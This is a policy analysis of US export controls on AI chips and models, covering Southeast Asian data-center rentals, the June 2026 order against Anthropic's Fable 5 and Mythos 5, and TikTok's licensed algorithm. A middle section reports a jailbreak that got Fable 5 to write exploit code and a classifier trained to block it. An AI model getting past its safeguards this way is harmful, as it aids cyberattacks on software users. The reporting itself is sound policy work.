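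The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Chips for a Malaysian university, a Singaporean bank or a Japanese cloud company in Johor need licenses, but chips for Google and Microsoft do not. This gives American cloud companies an advantage, since they can promise a customer chips without waiting for BIS. US officials had reserved most of the planned chips in the Gulf for American operators, and the rule may have a similar effect in Southeast Asia without setting a quota.

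A company can fall under either requirement or both. Indosat's purchase for INF Tech would now need a license because Indosat is not American. It would also need one under § 744.24, because 2,300 Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit. An American cloud company in Jakarta would avoid the first requirement but not the second.

BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the US export control system or Entity List designations. For countries that export heavily to the United States, import restrictions would affect much more than data centers.

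### Foundries, chip packagers and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A company that can neither buy nor rent AI chips may try to have its own made. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had stopped supplying a Chinese designer, Sophgo, after a chip made by TSMC was found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule and the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip.

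The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The change affects factories and packaging firms that handle chips for designers without BIS's "approved" or "authorized" status, and its effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS says the change is aimed at designers in destinations that need a license for AI chips. These now appear to include Singapore and Malaysia as well as China, so a Singaporean start-up designing an ordinary network chip on a modern process may find it harder to get the chip made. If the factory cannot overcome the presumption, it has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a product.

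The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement for chips, several license exceptions and the classification for model weights. These provisions had stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce them, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it still has jurisdiction over, for example, one shipped from Taiwan to Brazil.

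### A Malaysian operator with two tenants

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s that it installed before the rule. A Chinese AI company rents 600 of them and an American software company rents 1,000. The other 400 are idle.

The Chinese tenant's share has a TPP of about 9.5 million, so the operator needs no license to keep serving it. Another 200 chips would bring the total to about 12.7 million, so the operator would need a license before assigning them to the tenant, even though they are already in the building. If those chips were at a second site, the operator would still have to count them unless it ran the two sites as separate systems.

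The operator should also be careful about giving the idle chips to a different Chinese company. BIS refers to the "aggregate" computing power that a data center provides to companies from the listed countries, so the safe reading is to add up the computing power provided to all of its Chinese customers.

| Step | Chinese tenant | American tenant |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Headquarters, ultimate parent, owners, intended use, and whether it will resell access | The same questions, above all whether it will resell access to Chinese companies |
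| Renting chips already on site | License needed above 757 H100s in total, unless they run only commercial recommender systems | No license, unless Chinese companies get access above the limit |
| New chips that the tenant buys for itself | License needed, with a presumption of denial | No license, but the exporter must report |
| New chips that the operator buys | License needed | Probably needed, since the operator is Malaysian |
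| Later changes | Count again whenever the tenant expands or the operator links another site | Check again if a Chinese group buys the tenant |

The rule is least clear when the operator buys new chips for the American tenant. The exclusion covers American companies that receive or use the chips, and the operator could argue that its tenant is the user. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats data center services for third parties. Until BIS answers, the safest arrangement is for the American company to buy the chips itself and rent only space, power and cooling. If the operator takes delivery of the chips before handing them over, it may have to file the report.

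Each application would also let BIS set conditions. For instance, it could license the operator's next 1,000 chips only if the Chinese tenant left, even though that tenant is below the limit. Microsoft accepted similar conditions in the UAE.

### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Morrison Foerster says the rule's introduction makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley Rein reads the 2009 and 2014 opinions to mean that US export controls did not bar such access before November 2026.

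BIS might argue that the original chip sale required a license. It describes its older requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Malaysian operator ordered a cluster solely to serve one Chinese tenant, officials could say that the chips were for that tenant from the beginning and needed a license in 2024. But that reading would surprise companies that relied on BIS's published opinions, and BIS would have had little need for the new rule, § 744.24, if the old rules had already covered these cases.

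The dispute matters for existing data centers because of General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in items that someone exported unlawfully. If the original sales were violations, an operator that knew this could break the law by continuing to use or service its chips. An operator applying for a license by February would also give BIS a detailed account of its past Chinese business. Wiley Rein's view seems stronger for ordinary rentals than for cases where a Chinese company secretly controlled the operator.

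### How Malaysia, Singapore and investors responded

Malaysia's first response was to cooperate. On November 18, Johari told data center operators they should comply, and his government said it would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the Megaspeed listing, the trade ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

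Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not agree to any that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the US condition was that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule contains no such requirement, so he may have been referring to separate trade talks. On December 6 he called the restrictions "quite worrying" but under control for now, and Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that two ministers will assess the effects.

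Singapore asked for an arrangement of its own. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Wong called American claims that Singapore has excess capacity "misguided and wrong". Like G42 in Abu Dhabi, Singapore seems to be offering more American oversight in return for easier access to chips.

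Investors in Johor became more cautious. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that capital had not fled but that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Days after the rule appeared, a former manager of a Malaysian data center project, speaking anonymously, estimated that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. Data centers that serve online shops and social media may suffer less, partly because of the recommender exception.

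### Who can check the tenants?

Malaysia has told Washington that it lacks the information to enforce the rule. Johari said on December 1 that Malaysian authorities had no proper records of who was buying advanced chips there, and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Chip makers and server dealers hold many of those names. But a list of importers would show only who bought the chips, and § 744.24 depends on who uses them.

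The operator knows more than the government does, but it earns money from the tenant and may not want to look too closely. It may also be unable to tell who is using the chips. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in a third country, or rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, none of which would exceed the limit. The ban on indirect access covers renting through another company if the operator knows or should know about it. Splitting the chips among operators appears to be lawful, but it works poorly for training one large model, which needs fast connections between its chips. It would work better for running finished models or for many small experiments.

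The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement can be slow even after officials have identified a suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped sales in June 2025, and BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 17 months after that. US prosecutors have had more success with physical smuggling, and the Trump administration counts 17 defendants in six investigations. Smugglers leave invoices, shipping records and sometimes the chips themselves, while an illegal rental may leave little more than an account name and a usage log on a server in Johor. US officials would normally need Malaysia's help to obtain those records.

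## US export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In its November 2026 rule, BIS restricted chips that Chinese companies would use remotely, but it did not declare the remote use itself an export. The Commerce Department had gone further with AI models on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on July 1, after the department withdrew the order.

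BIS had written a rule on AI models in January 2025, but the rule covered only the transfer of weights, and BIS never enforced it.

### ECCN 4E091 and closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled model weights through ECCN 4E091, an entry it created as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the entry as a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control applied if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

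An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Assuming that chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed during training, 10²⁶ operations take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

That is 25,000 H100s running for nearly four months, or about 25 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Few companies could train a model with that much computing power in early 2025.

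LexBlog reported that developers would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, with a presumption of denial. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the rule's top tier of allied countries. A German company could therefore have received the weights without a license, but BIS would probably have denied a license to send them to a Polish one.

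BIS also tried to close two ways around the control. It extended the foreign direct product rule to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it also warned American cloud providers to scrutinize any customer that was a foreign company's US subsidiary and wanted to take away the weights of an advanced model trained for it.

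Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt regardless of their size, so a developer might have needed a license to send its weights to a customer in Warsaw but not to publish them openly.

BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until November 2026, so the entry was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. It would not have helped the department much, because it covered copies of the model weights, and Anthropic's customers never received any.

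### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a license for a particular item. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

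The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

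The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Unlike the controls on AI chip know-how, it made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Americans and green card holders needed no license, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time.

| Group | From June 12 | From June 26 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
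| Foreign customers | License needed | License still needed | No license |
| Foreign staff of approved US organizations | License needed | Exempt for Mythos 5 | No license |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | License needed | Exempt for Mythos 5 | No license |
| Americans and green card holders | No license needed, but no access | Mythos 5 for approved organizations | Fable 5 open to the public again |

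### The stated reason and the Amazon report

According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. Lutnick did not describe the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

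The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. The eight included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

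If those results are right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to cut off Fable 5 in particular, since a foreign intelligence service could have done the same work with a model already on the market. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it named the models, so outside researchers with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

The government says it was worried about more than one report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Anthropic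 also cites CAISI, saying the center's researchers agree that both the old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department has not published an evaluation that would reconcile the two accounts.

Even with those safeguards, officials had some reason for caution. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with a set of filters. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities, and officials who waited for proof of this would have acted too late.

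Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* recounts this history and quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This helps explain why people outside the government wanted to see the evidence, though it does not show that the order was retaliation.

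### How the order ended

The department eased the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with more safeguards than Mythos 5, so Anthropic's foreign engineers still needed a license to work on it for another four days.

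On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse harmless requests for help with code more often.

At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share new safeguards for testing, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The timing suggests that the classifier and the promises both mattered, but neither Lutnick nor Anthropic published a list of conditions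 for lifting the order.

### Is using a model an export?

A foreign national's use of a model in the United States is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to that person. A Claude user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

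BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also weigh against the order. Besides the opinions of 2009 and 2014, Mayer Brown cites one from 2011, and all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS power over remote access and would hardly have been needed if BIS already had that power.

Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model gives away the technology. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code as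 a deemed export. Distillation also requires many questions, so it would justify a limit on heavy users better than a ban that applies even to a Canadian lawyer asking a single question.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's individual answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop an item that already requires a license. But Lutnick's order restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

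The order's geographic reach is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while Lutnick required a license for every foreign national in the world. The government could argue that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a third country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry a factual basis but found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on this ground.

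Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for his evidence and criteria. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that license applications get. That may be correct for section 744.22, but Lutnick may still have had to follow the separate process for emerging technologies.

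Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts with much less reason to rule on the order.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, reached the public late even though no export order applied to it. In June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

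OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The limits ended on July 8.

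A request of this kind can restrict more than an export control can. Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, although in practice it stopped the company from doing so. The arrangement with OpenAI excluded every American company that was not on the list.

### Is this a licensing system?

President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for new models. Developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Section 3(c) rules out using the order for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

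Critics say the government has created a licensing system anyway, which Conner (2026) calls "de facto" in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Officials had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating developer could share its model with other governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

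The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August and declined to release it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The critics' argument depends on what happens to a company that doesn't volunteer. Since June, every developer has known that the Commerce Department can make a model unavailable within hours, without a hearing or a published standard. The obvious way to avoid this is to show officials the model first, and a developer that has done so will find it hard to refuse when they ask for a delay. Kessler came close to confirming the point in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company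 come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to skip the voluntary route now knew this.

The White House rejects this description. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald.

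There is a reasonable case for the informal approach. A detailed rule takes months to write, and a new model can make it obsolete. Without one, officials can respond to a specific danger in days and withdraw the restriction once the company has fixed the problem, which is roughly what they did with Fable 5. Neither set of restrictions lasted three weeks. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

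The critics are right about the pressure on companies, but "licensing" is an imperfect word for it. Under a licensing law, a developer would know which models need approval, how long the review may take and how to appeal. Anthropic wants something closer to that. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also points to a commercial risk, since foreign buyers who cannot count on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

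### What a foreign company risks by building on a US model

If a software company in Munich sells a product that depends on an American model, the US government's ability to cut off the company's access to the model depends mainly on where the weights are and who controls them.

| How the company gets the model | What the US government can stop | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet, through the developer's programming interface (API) | All use, within hours | Its own code and data |
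| Closed weights hosted by an American cloud provider | All use, and the transfer of weights to data centers abroad | Its own code and data |
| Closed weights delivered to the company | Delivery, updates and transfers to others | A working copy |
| Published weights | Very little | A working copy |

API access is the most vulnerable to a government cutoff in practice, although the government's legal authority over it is the weakest. Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived, and its customers lost the models long before any court could have ruled on that authority. Contracts with the developer are unlikely to protect customers, because they usually excuse a supplier that stops service to comply with the law.

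Hosting by a cloud provider gives little extra protection. After the order ended, Anthropic also had to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. If the servers are abroad, for example in Frankfurt, the government has a second and stronger argument, because someone has to send the weights out of the United States. China's draft controls of October 2026 cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs, a distinction Lutnick did not make.

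When a developer delivers a model's weights to a customer, the government's best chance to intervene is before delivery. The Harvard essay concludes that giving someone access to weights probably is a release of technology, so a license requirement would have a stronger legal basis. Once the Munich company has a copy, an order to the developer cannot switch it off. Much like Hygon after 2019, the company would keep a working design but get no successor. But the leading American developers rarely hand over the weights of their best closed models, so few foreign customers have this option.

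Closed weights remain subject to export controls after the removal of 4E091. They no longer have their own entry on the control list, so most transfers need no license by default. But the EAR still apply to unpublished American technology, and BIS can forbid a transfer to a company on the Entity List or for military intelligence or weapons purposes. It can also send another "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also define the models of concern by their technical features and put them in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no permanent entry yet. Developers would then at least know in advance which models were covered.

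Export controls largely cannot reach published weights because the EAR exclude published technology and nobody can recall the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A rule against publishing weights would raise constitutional problems. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections either way.

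The Munich company can reduce its risk by testing its product on a second model, preferably one whose weights it can run itself. It may also have to tell its American supplier more about its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but they would also make a future order easier for Washington to maintain. Officials had a strong reason to end the June order quickly because it cut off American businesses too, whereas an order that affected only foreigners could last much longer.

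## TikTok's licensed algorithm and China's 2020 controls

A foreign company that builds on an American AI model can lose access to it if the US government orders it cut off. TikTok's American business depends on China in a similar way. Since January 22, 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners has run the app in the United States, but ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, reportedly still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

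After China expanded the Catalogue, its list of restricted technologies, in August 2020, ByteDance needed a government license to sell or license its algorithm abroad, which helps explain this arrangement. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's US operations to separate from ByteDance and barred the two from cooperating on the algorithm.

### The August 2020 additions to the Catalogue

On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations within 90 days. Microsoft and Walmart were bidding together, and Oracle led another group. On August 28, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the Catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added 23 restricted items and changed 21 others, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020).

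Two of the additions mattered for TikTok. CSET's translation, *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020), lists one as "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", with no further detail. The other is "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", such as speech recognition and microphone arrays. Neither entry had a threshold like the US limits on chip performance, so on its face the first covered a small online bookshop's recommendations as well as TikTok's.

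The ministries later made the recommendation entry more specific. The Ministry of Commerce's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023) lists techniques for learning users' preferences through continuous training on huge amounts of data, sensing those preferences in real time, modeling the features of content, and matching content to preferences, along with the large-scale computing that supports them. The entry on AI interaction now covers only technology made for Chinese and minority languages, so the recommendation entry is the main obstacle to exporting TikTok's algorithm.

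The day after the 2020 announcement, Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said both new entries were relevant to the TikTok sale, according to Xinhua's *Planned TikTok deal entails China's approval under revised catalogue*. Cui argued that TikTok could not keep running smoothly without ByteDance's algorithm, so ByteDance would have to sell or license it to the buyer, and either would be an export that needed approval. He suggested that ByteDance consider suspending substantive negotiations, which Chinese rules allow only after a first approval.

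MOFCOM denied targeting TikTok. Its spokesman, Gao Feng, called the revision routine (Zhong, 2020, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*). The ministry had published draft revisions in July 2018, long before Trump's order, which partly supports the denial. But the early draft doesn't explain why the ministries finished the revision two weeks after the order, and they could have added the entry on recommendation technology late. CSET's translator thought that by quoting a professor instead of an official, Xinhua let Beijing signal opposition to a sale while keeping room to approve one.

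### What the 2024 act demanded

ByteDance still owned TikTok's US operations when the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) became law in April 2024. The act bans app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or updating ByteDance's apps in the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a deadline for TikTok of 270 days after enactment, and the ban took effect on that date, January 19, 2025. A company that violates the ban faces a fine of up to $5,000 for each user who gets the app as a result, or up to $850 billion for all of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

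ByteDance could avoid the ban only through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president finds meets two conditions. First, a foreign adversary must no longer control the app. The act presumes such control if people or companies from a country such as China own at least 20 percent. Second, the sale must rule out any "operational relationship" between the app's US operations and ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

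ByteDance could have obeyed both Chinese and American law by selling the algorithm outright with Beijing's approval, or by selling TikTok without the algorithm and leaving the buyer to write a new one. But Beijing had little reason to approve a sale of the algorithm, and without it TikTok would have lost much of what made it popular. A license was easier for Beijing to accept, since the technology would stay in Chinese ownership, but harder to reconcile with the American ban on cooperation.

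Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, writes that letting ByteDance keep the algorithm resolved one of the hardest issues in the talks, because Beijing would have had to approve an outright sale. If Cui was right, Beijing had to approve a license too, so ByteDance still needed approval, although licensing the algorithm made it more likely.

ByteDance missed the January 2025 deadline and briefly took TikTok offline. Trump, who returned to office the next day, delayed enforcement four times while talks went on. American and Chinese officials agreed on a framework in Madrid in mid-September. On September 25, Trump (2025) determined in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* that the planned deal would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the agreements to carry it out.

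### Who owns and runs the American app

The private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, just below the legal limit of 20 percent. These figures come from Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. New investors hold half of the venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30 percent or so, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans*. Investors from outside China and the other listed countries do not count toward the 20 percent limit, so these holdings can be lawful even though much of the venture's money comes from existing ByteDance backers.

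The venture decides on content moderation for American users and protects their data. It is also supposed to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on US user data in Oracle's American cloud. Oracle helps it review the source code. Most of the seven directors are American, but TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, also has a seat.

ByteDance kept most of the parts of the app that make money. TikTok's other US companies, which remain outside the venture, handle advertising, e-commerce and marketing. They also manage "interoperability", which lets US and foreign users see each other's videos. Some US employees learned they would work for a ByteDance company called TT Commerce & Global Services instead of the venture, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

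Vice President JD Vance valued the deal at about $14 billion. Gordon calls this surprisingly low for such a large audience and attributes it partly to the venture's limited role. Bloomberg reported that the venture may also pay ByteDance a license fee of up to half of its US profits. If the fee were half and ByteDance received 19.9 percent of the rest, in line with its ownership stake, it would collect about 60 percent of the profits.

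The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) that ByteDance "didn't give up much". It compared the venture with Apple's data center in Guizhou, where a company owned by the local government holds Chinese users' data, and judged ByteDance's terms better than Apple's.

### What is on record about the license

Trump's order and the founding announcement describe what the venture will do with the algorithm, but neither mentions a license. The main source for the license is a memo that Chew sent to employees in December 2025. According to Trivium China's account of the memo, ByteDance keeps the intellectual property and licenses the algorithm to the venture for a fee. Legis1 describes a Congressional Research Service analysis in which ByteDance likewise owns the underlying technology and licenses "a copy". The license almost certainly exists,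 since Chew runs TikTok and had no obvious reason to mislead employees about it, but its terms are less certain.

| Point | Best public basis |
|---|---|
| ByteDance's 19.9 percent and the 15 percent stakes | Founding announcement |
| Retraining on US data | Trump's order and the founding announcement |
| Advertising and e-commerce outside the venture | Founding announcement |
| ByteDance's ownership of the algorithm, and a license for a fee | Chew's memo, through press and analysts' accounts |
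| A fee of up to half of US profits | Bloomberg's report |
| Chinese approval | Officials' remarks and press accounts |

Beijing almost certainly agreed to the deal in some form. After the Madrid talks, Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the two sides had reached a basic consensus that included licensing the algorithm's intellectual property. He added that the Chinese government would review the technology export, according to the Internet Governance Project. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), a hostile commentary, reported in December that China had signed off. Trump thanked the Chinese side when the deal closed, according to LexisNexis' *TikTok establishes joint venture to end US ban threat*. ByteDance would also have taken an enormous risk in China by closing without permission.

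These accounts do not establish what form the approval took. Political consent in trade talks is different from a MOFCOM export license, which could cover only a single copy of the algorithm or also later updates and help from engineers in China. The Internet Governance Project raised this question before the deal closed. The answer matters as much under American law as under Chinese law, because the more support Beijing allowed ByteDance to give, the harder it is to argue that the two companies no longer cooperate on the algorithm.

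### What the venture can do with code, weights and new data

A video app's recommendation system usually picks candidates from millions of videos, predicts how a particular user would react to each one, and ranks them. The source code determines which signals the system records, how the model is built and how predictions are turned into a ranking. The trained weights contain what the model has learned about users and videos. With both, and enough computing power, the venture could run the current feed without ByteDance's help.

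Retraining from scratch removes whatever ByteDance's model had learned, including any bias in its weights that a reader of the code would miss, but some of the old behavior may survive if the venture starts from ByteDance's weights. Data from American users can also carry traces of the old system, because they could react only to the videos it had shown them.

Retraining the algorithm does not remove rules written into its code. Suppose the feed scores each video by the chance that a user finishes it plus five times the chance that the user shares it. One video has chances of 60 and 2 percent, so it scores 0.6 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.70. A second, on another topic, has chances of 50 and 3 percent and scores 0.65. If a rule multiplies the score of every video on the first one's topic by 0.9, the first drops to 0.63 and ranks below the second. Retraining changes the predicted chances but not the 0.9,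 so the venture has to find the rule by reading the code or testing the feed. Even then, the rule might have an innocent purpose, such as keeping the feed varied.

| What the venture needs | What it can do alone | Where ByteDance may still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Inspect and run it, and change it if the license allows | Fixes, new features, engineers who know the code |
| Trained weights | Run the feed and train further | Newer model designs |
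| Data on users and videos | Retrain on what Americans watch | Data on foreign videos and accounts |
| The right to use the code | Whatever the license permits | Renewal, fees, limits on changes |

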